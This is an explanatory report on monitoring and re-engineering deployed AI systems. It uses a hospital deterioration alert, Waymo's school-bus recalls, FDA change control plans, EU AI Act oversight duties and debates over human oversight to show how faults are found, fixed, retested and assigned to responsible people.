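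The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, has run it since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send in reports, and NASA's analysts remove the names, look for hazards and send out alerts. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year, but because they are voluntary, they can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is.

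Efforts to copy this for AI have been partial. The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI launched in 2020, accepts cases of near harm as well as harm, but it relies heavily on news stories, which rarely cover near misses. In 2024 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started a scheme through which companies can share anonymised reports of AI incidents. It cannot offer immunity from a regulator, which is a large part of why pilots report. In 2026 NHTSA declined to add near misses to its crash-reporting order because of the extra work for companies, which it estimates already spend 19,208 hours a year on the order.

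Voluntary reports also need to be supplemented with logs, because nurses often never learn what happened to a patient, and logs can reveal near misses that nobody recognised at the time. Nurses can report details that the logs don't record, such as that a patient was on the floor or that a nurse believed the button only stopped the ringing.

The logs also help the hospital interpret the number of reports. Suppose nurses report nine late reviews in the scheme's first year and 45 in its second, while the log search finds 90 each year. The number of late reviews has not changed, but nurses now report half of them instead of a tenth. A manager who saw only the reports would think that late reviews had become five times as common.

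## Changing the system and testing it again

The hospital's investigators traced 90 late reviews to a button that silences an alert and also stops it from reaching the nurse in charge. The hospital now has to decide what to change, then check that the change works and has not broken anything else. Re-engineering means changing the model, interface, procedures, training or conditions of use in response to what people found once the system was in use. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) found in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* that engineers who re-engineer learned models mostly improvise and rely on their own expertise.

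### Choosing a response

The table lists the possible responses roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Response | Usual time | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | Minutes | Ends all its faults at once | Staff lose its help and may be out of practice |
| Narrow the conditions of use | Hours to days | Keeps the system where it works | Someone must know where the fault occurs and enforce the limit |
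| Change the procedure or training | Days to weeks | Needs no new software | Depends on people having time and remembering |
| Change the interface | Weeks | Helps every user, including agency staff | Users must unlearn the old screen |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Minutes if it is ready, otherwise weeks | Staff already know how it behaves | Brings back its old faults |
| Retrain or redesign | Months | Can remove the cause | Can add new errors, so it needs the most retesting |

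Two of these would not help with the button. The earlier version of the software has the same button, and retraining the model would not help because its alerts were correct. Switching the alert off would end the late reviews, which affect about 27 deteriorating patients a year. But if nurses otherwise use the alert well, they find 920 patients a year with it and 600 without. Switching it off would then mean finding about six fewer patients a week to spare one patient a delay every two weeks. If their habits are as poor as in the earlier exercise, which implied a total of 580, they would find no fewer patients without the alert. The hospital therefore needs its measurements of reliance before it can choose.

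The hospital can also combine a fast response with a slow one. From tonight, the nurse in charge checks every answered alert after 20 minutes. Meanwhile, the vendor replaces the button with two, "Silence" and "I am going", and changes the system so that it keeps passing the alert on until someone records a review. The hospital drops the extra check only when it has evidence that the new buttons work.

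Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has narrowed its cars' conditions of use in this way. Its cars could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by April 20, while still developing a remedy. Waymo also restricted freeway driving when its cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, according to NHTSA.

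Restricting a system gives its operators time to fix it, but someone has to decide when to lift the restriction. Waymo resumed freeway service in the summer. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that three of its cars then entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, California, on separate occasions, and that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them from the state's freeways. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), Waymo halted freeway driving across the US and filed another recall on November 19. A hospital that removes its alert from one ward should write down, on the same day, what test result it would need to restore the alert.

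### Controlling a change

Suppose the vendor now offers a retrained model. On the hospital's 20,000 stored records, it misses 150 deteriorating patients instead of 200 and gives no more false alerts than before.

The hospital begins with a written description of the change that gives the old and new version numbers, the fault the change is meant to correct, the data the vendor used to train the new version, everything else in the update, and how to restore the old version. New training data or settings can change a learned model a great deal even if the program's source code stays the same. The description should cover one change at a time. If the new buttons and the new model arrive in the same week and fewer reviews are late afterwards, nobody will know which one helped.

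Next, the clinical safety lead goes through the list of assumptions and earlier tests and marks those that the change could affect.

| Earlier decision | How the new model affects it | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the alert off if blood results and medicines are both missing | The new model may depend more on one of them | Replay the records with the data removed |
| Monthly chart counts only misses above 20 | The new model should miss 12 or 13 a month, so a return to the old 17 would not show | Set a lower number, about 15 |
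| Training cases use the old model's misses | Many of those patients now get an alert | Choose new cases |
| Every alert reaches a nurse on duty | Installing the update may reset the phone settings | Send an alert for a made-up patient on each ward |

The hospital then runs regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that what worked still works. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that a revised model can be more accurate overall and still get cases wrong that its predecessor got right, so the hospital has to compare the two versions patient by patient. Suppose the new model catches 140 of the 200 patients the old one missed, but misses 90 of the 800 the old one caught. The catch rate would rise from 80% to 85%, but comparing only those rates would not reveal the 90 new misses.

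The hospital can limit the number of new misses rather than ban them, since no retrained model would pass a ban. It can also require that the catch rate not fall on any type of ward, and have a doctor read the 90 records. If 70 of them belong to patients who had surgery the day before, the hospital can keep the old version on the surgical wards.

The stored records go out of date as patients change, so the hospital has to add recent ones. It should also keep a fixed set so that it can compare versions over several years. The vendor must not train on either set, or the model may score well on those patients because it has already learned their outcomes.

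When one model changes in a system that contains several learned models, engineers need to test both that model and its effect on the others. Chandrasekaran and colleagues write that engineers may retest the whole system after changing a single model, which takes a lot of time. The researchers knew of no work on doing this more efficiently. Until such work exists, a full retest is the safer choice where an error could kill someone.

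Nurses who did not help to develop the change then try it in simulated shifts, with planted failures that include patients from the new group of 90. After that, the hospital releases the new version in stages, as it did the first one. During an update, a nurse who moves between wards may use two versions on the same day, so the screen should show which one is running.

Finally, somebody watches for the original fault. If the old rate would have produced about three cases in a period and none occur, that shows the fault has become rarer, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, but not that it is gone. The button caused 90 late reviews a year on 20 wards. If the hospital tries the new buttons on two wards, where it would expect nine late reviews a year without the fix, it has to wait about four months. On ten wards, it has to wait about three and a half weeks.

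### How a better model can make a worse team

The 90 new misses are a problem because nurses do not expect them. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied how well an update fits what users have learned about the previous version. They call an update compatible to the extent that it stays right where the old version was right:

$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

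For the deteriorating patients, this is 710 out of 800, or about 89%.

Assume that nurses act on every alert and so find every patient it flags. They have also studied the old version's misses and know, for example, to look hard at patients with few recent blood tests. They therefore find 160 of the 200 patients the old version misses, as well as the 800 it flags, for a total of 960.

The new version flags 850 patients and misses 150. Of those 150, 60 are the kind the old version also missed, and nurses find 48 of them, the same 80% as before. The old version would have sent an alert for the other 90, so nurses have learned not to worry about such patients when there isn't one. They find 27 of these, or 30%. The total found falls to 925, which is 35 fewer patients a year, even though the new model is better.

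| | Old version | New version at first | New version once nurses know its gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the alert | 800 | 850 | 850 |
| Familiar misses that nurses find | 160 of 200 | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| New misses that nurses find | None to find | 27 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Total found | 960 | 925 | 970 |

To match the old total, nurses would have to find 62 of the 90 new misses, or 69%. In a simulation where 60 nurses each see one such patient, about 41 nurses would have to catch the miss. If nurses learn the new gaps as well as they knew the old ones, the hospital will find ten more patients a year than it did with the old version. But if learning them takes a full year, during which the hospital finds 35 fewer, it will need another three and a half years to make up the loss, and it will never do so if a new update arrives every year. Training nurses on the 90 records before the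 release is therefore worth more than most improvements to the model.

The loss depends on nurses having known the old version well, so the most experienced teams have the most to lose from an update. If nurses find only 30% of missed patients of either kind, the hospital finds 860 patients in total with the old version and 895 with the new one, and it should install the new version at once.

Bansal and colleagues tested standard training methods on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that they do not produce compatible updates. They also ran experiments in which people worked with a simulated AI, and an incompatible update made the team perform worse even though the AI had become more accurate. Participants quickly found out whether the AI had been right, so they learned its weak points. Nurses often never find out whether the AI was right, so many wards may be closer to the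 case where a more accurate model simply helps.

The researchers' remedy is to train the model with an extra, adjustable penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right, on top of the normal penalty for every error. A larger extra penalty makes the update more compatible but usually less accurate. For the hospital, such a version might miss 165 patients, of whom 155 are familiar and 10 new. It would flag 835, and nurses would find 124 of the familiar cases and 3 of the new ones, so 962 patients would get help in the first year. That is 37 more than with the more accurate version, which misses 150. Once nurses had learned both versions' gaps, 970 patients would get help with the more accurate version and 967 with the compatible one. The penalty is most useful where updates are frequent or staff are hard to train. It would be a mistake to use it to preserve an old version's gaps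 just because everyone is used to them.

### Waymo cars and school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, and wait until it has finished. Waymo's cars began to break this rule after a software update. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had long included a feature that kept the car from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could determine that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking it, and make the car drive on. This happened only when the old feature and the new prediction method were used together.

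Waymo later identified an event on September 22 as the first. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the fault that month. On October 30 a company committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and 17.

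By then, the city's school district, Austin ISD (2025), had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. In one of these, a car drove past the bus while a student was still in the road. Installation took until November 17, so some of the cars involved may not have had the new software yet. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that school officials pointed to at least three incidents after that date.

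The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. On November 24, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether the company had done so. Waymo declined the district's request. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient. The recall Waymo filed on December 10 covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction.

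On what was known in November 2025, the district had a better case for a pause than Waymo had for continuing to drive. None of the events Waymo linked to this fault involved a collision, and its safety board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. In a statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo says its cars have one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers do. A pause might have raised the risk if people who could not get a Waymo took cars with worse drivers instead. But the one-twelfth figure covers all driving, and the fault concerned a few hours a day when children cross the road in front of the car. A pause in those hours would have done little harm and could have ended as soon as Waymo had evidence that the fix worked.

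The violations continued. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, where people advise cars in unclear situations. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

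School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the district's count at 24 in mid-January. That is five more in about seven weeks, or 0.7 a week, half the earlier rate. The correction probably helped, but schools were closed for part of that time, and nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars encountered in either period. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports another incident on March 25, which the NTSB added to its investigation.

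On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully in place, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, because at the January rate it would have received many by November. However, the summer holidays explain some of the gap, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or officer records it. The NTSB's preliminary report gives no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

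### What a retest would have had to include

Waymo says it validated the correction before installing it, but the recall report does not describe the tests. A basic test would replay every known violation with the new software, but that would have been too narrow. Waymo tied 12 citations to the fault it described, while Austin had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. This gap was a reason to look for a second fault, though it does not prove there was one, because some violations may never have led to a citation.

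The tests therefore had to check whether the car would pass a stopped school bus for any reason. In the incident that prompted NHTSA's investigation, the car came out of a side street and turned across the front of the bus. Testers would vary the direction of approach, the number of lanes, the pattern of the lights, how long the bus waits, and whether other cars are driving past it. Waymo and the district later collected data together on different light patterns.

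The whole system needed testing as well as the part that had changed. In the August release, a test of the new predictions alone could have shown an improvement even if the whole system performed worse. The correction also needed a regression test to check that cars still kept out of the way of priority vehicles, since a car that now waits too long might block an ambulance.

The whole system also includes the remote agents. On January 12 the car stopped, then moved after an agent gave a wrong answer. Testers could have shown agents recorded scenes under normal workload, some with a bus whose lights were hard to see, and counted the wrong answers. They would also have had to decide what a car should do if its cameras show an extended stop arm and the agent says there is none. Remaining stopped delays the trip by a minute or so. Asking a second agent would help only if the two do not make the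 same mistake for the same reason, such as a poor picture. NHTSA had raised the subject before the January incident, on December 3, when it asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and how the company changes the agents' interface.

The same letter asked how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate the rate of violations. If the old software passed one stopped bus in 1,000, to use an invented figure, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show that the new software was any better. It could have collected them with a human driver on board to brake if necessary.

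Austin averaged 1.5 violations a week, so going by the calendar alone, it would have taken at least two school weeks without a violation, after every car had the update, to show an improvement. Waymo gave its assurance on the day installation began. The same release also included other changes to how the cars behaved around school buses, which makes it harder to tell which changes helped.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

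Waymo did not need NHTSA's permission for the August release because American car makers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator acts on defects afterwards. Makers of medical devices, by contrast, generally need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that could retrain its model every few months would therefore have to either go through constant reviews or leave the model out of date.

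The FDA addresses this problem with predetermined change control plans. The maker submits a plan with the device, and the agency reviews both together. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI in December 2024. Under the guidance, a plan should have three parts: a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make; a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result against criteria fixed in advance, and delivering the update to users; and an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another.

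The maker can then make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol and the update passes its test. It cannot release an update that fails, or use the plan to give the device a new intended use. It normally has to go back to the agency to make a change the plan leaves out or to alter the plan significantly.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper describes hypothetical software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker's plan would allow it to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms while still detecting as many unstable patients. A claim that the software could predict instability 15 minutes ahead would go beyond the plan and need a new review. One early real case was Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it with such a plan in February 2020.

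The plans help with safety as well as speed, because the maker has to commit to a pass mark before it sees the result. Critics doubt that anyone can foresee enough. Boris Babic and three colleagues argued in *Science* in 2019 that regulators should give priority to monitoring risks while systems are in use, since small updates or new kinds of data can cause large and unexpected errors. The agency also reviews the method rather than each update, so it relies heavily on the maker to run its own tests honestly and well. A plan saves little work if it lists only a few small changes, but if it is very broad, the agency is approving models that do not exist yet.

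A plan can also be too permissive. Suppose the vendor of the hospital's alert had a plan that allowed any retrained model that catches at least 80% of deteriorating patients and gives no more false alerts. The version that misses 150 patients would pass easily, so the vendor could install it without a new review, and the number of patients found would fall from 960 to 925. A better plan would also limit the number of new misses, require a test with nurses, and make the vendor send hospitals examples of the new misses before the update arrives.

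Even a good plan covers only the vendor's changes. No regulator reviews the hospital's own changes beforehand, such as dropping the four-hourly checks or using the alert on a new ward, although either could harm more patients than a bad update. The hospital has to put its own changes through the same steps, and its contract should allow it to refuse the vendor's update until it has finished them.

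## Deciding who monitors and who can stop the system

A hospital can refuse a vendor's update only if somebody there has the authority to refuse it, the test results to judge it by and the staff to run the tests. Often no single person has all three. The vendor knows how it trained the model and what has gone wrong at other hospitals, while the hospital knows how its wards work and what happened to its patients later. A nurse usually sees a failure first but can't tell whether it is happening anywhere else. A regulator sees little of this directly, but it gets reports from many hospitals and vendors and can order a vendor to act.

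### A responsibility table for the alert

The hospital can write down who has what before anything goes wrong.

| | Data they see | Review date | Budget | What they can suspend | Whom they must tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Its own tests, and the hospital's logs and outcomes | Monthly, and before each update | Engineers' time, fixed in the contract | The software at every customer | Every hospital with that version, within a day, and the regulator |
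| Chief executive | Missed patients, exceptions and overdue checks | Quarterly | Controls the hospital's money | Any use of the alert | The board, and patients who came to harm |
| Clinical safety lead, or a named deputy | Logs, outcomes and late checks on all wards | Monthly | 1,400 staff hours a year | The alert on any ward | The vendor, the wards and the regulator |
| Nurse in charge of a ward | Whether the alert is running, and which alerts nobody has acted on | Every handover | An on-call nurse for extra rounds | The alert on her own ward | The clinical safety lead and the next shift |
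| Regulator | Incident reports, and records it demands | A set date for each open case | Public money | Sales of the product | Other hospitals and vendors |

The 1,400 hours cover the nurses' monthly practice cases (960 hours), 15 minutes to read each of the 1,000 records of patients who deteriorated (250 hours), and about half a day a week of the clinical safety lead's time (200 hours).

Letting nurses switch the alert off means that the person who sees a problem can act at once. Managers may worry about nurses doing this for no good reason, but the risk is small compared with the benefit. If nurses use the alert well, it helps the hospital find 320 more patients a year, or 16 per ward. Needless 12-hour stops on one ward would therefore lead to one missed patient for about every 45 stops. Restarting can wait for the clinical safety lead, because a nurse who wants the alert back may not know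 why it failed.

### What happens when a cell is empty

Suppose the nurse in charge has no authority to suspend the alert. At 1 a.m. on a Saturday she notices that alerts have stopped throughout the hospital, though the screens look normal. Only the clinical safety lead can declare the alert off, and he returns at 9 a.m. on Monday. About six patients deteriorate in those 56 hours. Nurses find 60% of such patients when they know the alert is off, but 30% when they take its silence to mean that patients are well. Because of the delay, they miss about two patients they would otherwise have found, even though the nurse in charge noticed the fault immediately.

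The Metrorail controller who asked for manual driving in the snow was in the same position, because the decision belonged to his superintendent, who refused. Austin's school district was too, since it counted Waymo's violations but could only ask the company to stop. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings described people who could oversee autonomous vehicles but could not intervene to prevent a crash.

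The other columns matter too. If the nurse may suspend the alert but has no extra nurse to call, she will probably leave a bad alert running, because suspending it would leave the ward without enough rounds. If nobody has set a review date, a temporary exception becomes permanent. If the vendor has no duty to tell its other customers, those customers keep using the button that caused the late reviews. Across 50 hospitals like this one, about 110 deteriorating patients would wait too long each month that the vendor said nothing.

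If a cell in the table names two people, each may assume the other is acting, which can be as bad as naming no one. The deputy therefore has authority only when the lead is away, and the rota has to show when that is.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, assigns some of these duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The alert would most likely fall in this class, because software that informs treatment usually counts in the EU as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

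The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it while it is running. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it in a safe state. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

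The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system in use. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could put people at risk, it must suspend the system and tell the developer and the authorities. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it introduces the system.

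Article 26 therefore covers the authority to suspend use of the system and the duty to tell others. It is less specific about money and dates, since "support" could mean an extra nurse or just a telephone number. The deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months. This minimum is too short for the hospital, whose investigators found the 90 late reviews by searching a full year of alerts.

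The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the developer to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, including, where relevant, data on how the system interacts with other AI. This data "may be provided by deployers". The vendor cannot count the patients its system missed without the hospital's outcome data, so the contract should state what the hospital sends and when.

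Under Article 73, developers report serious incidents to the national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within ten if someone has died. A serious incident is one where the system directly or indirectly led to harm such as death, serious injury or a breach of fundamental rights. The case of the patient with kidney damage would meet that definition, but most of the 90 late reviews did no lasting harm and would not. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the maker reports injuries under the EU's medical device rules. The hospital should therefore ask the vendor which authority will get each report.

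### The postponed dates

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring and credit assessment. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The National Law Review includes medical devices in this group.

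In practice, the vendor of the alert would have until August 2028 to comply with Articles 72 and 73. Both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk start on the later dates. This is easy to miss because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus did not move.

Older systems may remain exempt for longer. If the vendor lawfully sells one copy of the alert before the August 2028 date, it can keep selling that design without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares vendors from redoing finished work, but it also gives them a reason to put off a major repair.

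### Guidance and standards

Much of the practical detail is unfinished. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for developers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The Act originally called for a binding template, but the Omnibus made it voluntary so that developers could fit monitoring to their own organisations. In September 2025, the Commission released draft guidance and a template for reporting serious AI incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has written its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

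A developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard counts as harmonised once the EU has published its reference for this purpose. Harmonised standards on human oversight are still being developed, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026.

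The quality management standard, EN 18286, is further along. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as adopted on 12 July 2026 and taking effect on 14 October. However, CEN's catalogue entry, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), marked it "Not Harmonized" after the June vote. A vendor should check its status before relying on it.

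In October 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on some drafts if the comment stage goes well. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments then go into the next version, so the first version of a standard could contain mistakes that someone has already pointed out.

### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

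The physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training on AI, so a warning in the manual may not prevent automation bias, even if a vendor could argue that it meets the AI Act's requirement. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the uneven way the Act divides responsibility for the bias between developers and deployers. They argue that its focus on developers neglects causes in the place where people use the system. On the ward, those causes include how many patients a nurse has and how many false alerts she has just answered, neither of which the vendor controls. They want standards to draw on research into how people work with AI and to hold both developers and deployers accountable.

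The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level. These rules set no limit on how often nurses may accept a missed alert, so the hospital has to set one itself, as it did when it required 30 of 60 nurses to review the patient the alert missed.

### How airlines assign responsibility

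Airlines organise these duties through a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding which risks to accept and checking that the precautions work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required airlines to have one since 2018, and in 2024 it extended the rule to charter operators and some manufacturers.

The rule requires each company to name an accountable executive, who has final authority over operations, controls the money and staff, and remains responsible for safety. The company must also state which managers may accept a risk and give employees a confidential way to report hazards. If it finds a hazard, it must notify any company it works with that could reduce the risk. In the hospital's table, these requirements would fill the cells for budget, authority and telling others. Separately, US law gives a flight's captain final say over its operation,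 so the person closest to the danger can refuse to take off.

The AI Act sets duties for the developer and deployer of each AI product. An airline's safety management system covers the whole operation, so it also applies when a staff shortage or late data causes a problem. The EU has kept aviation largely separate from the AI Act. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but those requirements do not apply directly to aircraft.

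It is hard to say how much safety management systems have reduced the risk of flying, because fatal airline accidents in the US were already rare when the systems became compulsory. Adopting such a system also doesn't guarantee that it will work. In 2025 the NTSB found that Boeing's voluntary system had been inadequate before a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. A hospital could copy the role of accountable executive and still fail if the person appointed never reads the monthly figures.

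### US medical devices and defence

The US medical device rules mostly concern harm that has already happened. If a device may have caused a death, the hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must also report serious injuries to the manufacturer. The manufacturer generally has 30 days to pass what it learns to the FDA. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. The FDA largely lets hospitals decide who monitors a device and who may switch it off.

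Defence practice is stricter for weapons than for other AI. Tradewind AI quotes a Pentagon rule that an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions or surroundings change substantially. The review must come before formal development and again before fielding, so a named authority can stop the change. For AI in general, AI.mil's *Testing and Evaluation* offers self-assessment questions, but a team could answer yes to all of them without having decided who would retire a system. The questions include whether the team has tools for continuous monitoring and clear signs that it is time to retire a system.

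### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks legal requirements for human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made by software alone, while others require that officials be free to overrule the software or that their involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that people cannot do what these policies expect, because the evidence shows that they follow the software's wrong advice, reject its right advice and often make the result worse.

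He also argues that such policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision. This reassures the public, though the official may catch few errors, and it shifts blame from the agency and vendor to the official. A critic in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that people treat oversight as a "panacea".

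Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, an agency has to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. Then the public reviews that justification, and the agency cannot adopt the algorithm without democratic approval. In the exercise with 200 past cases, nurses accepted the alert's silence in 70% of the cases where it wrongly stayed silent, so the hospital's alert would have failed the first stage.

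Defenders of oversight can reply that it fails under conditions that organisations can change. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), propose that an effective overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. The Metrorail controller lacked that power, and the nurse who silenced the correct alert did not know what the button did. Giving the controller the power and the nurse the information would have been more useful than abolishing their jobs. Article 14 also presents oversight as a protection against risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, including accuracy and risk management, have been applied, so a developer cannot lawfully use oversight to excuse a bad model.

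People do stop some errors. In the lung pathology trial, readers adopted the model's error and did harm in only 12 of 120 cases. The evidence therefore doesn't support the strongest form of the objection either, which is the claim in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that there is no evidence oversight works.

Green is right that a hospital should show that nurses catch the alert's mistakes before relying on them to do so, and the simulation with 60 nurses is a practical way to test this. His second stage suits a welfare agency or a police force better than a ward, though a hospital could publish its results and have its board vote in public. Neither stage helps when blood results stop arriving at 3 a.m., because a committee that approved the alert last year cannot switch it off. The people who review an algorithm for the public can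 also become complacent, and nobody has tested them with planted errors.

### Do hospitals monitor in practice?

A large minority of American hospitals that use predictive models have not tested them on their own patients. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those hospitals got them from the company that supplied their records system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% reported evaluating them for accuracy on their own data and 44% reported checking them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to have run these checks.

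The rest relied largely on tests done by others, and such tests had poorly predicted how Epic's first sepsis model would perform in Michigan.

The US government's health technology office reported higher figures for 2024. About 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and roughly four in five of those said they evaluated or monitored it after installation. Both surveys relied on hospitals' own reports, and "monitoring" can mean anything from a daily chart to one meeting a year. A hospital can also monitor a model carefully without giving anyone the authority to switch it off.

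Some hospitals may not know how many AI models they have. At the National Academies workshop, the Harvard physician David Bates named Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, as a leader in cataloguing its AI. He also said that work on many other risks in medicine depends on spontaneous reports from staff, which reduce harm less than people would like.

There are few published figures on how much staff time an audit takes. *Considerations in the Reliability and Fairness Audits of Predictive Models for Advance Care Planning* (Jonathan Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports that a Stanford team spent 115 hours over eight to ten months auditing two models that help doctors decide which patients to talk to about end-of-life care. At that rate, a hospital with 50 models would need about 2,900 hours to audit each of them once, or nearly two full-time employees for a year. Some of the models would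 probably change before the audits were finished.

Continuous monitoring takes more staff time. Monitoring the hospital's alert takes 1,400 hours, which is most of one full-time post, or a little over four hours for each of the 320 additional patients found in a good year. The alert is worth that time, but the hospital could not staff the same monitoring for 50 models. It should reserve this level of monitoring for systems whose failure could kill someone, use simple automatic checks for the rest, and turn down a new high-risk model if nobody is available to monitor it.
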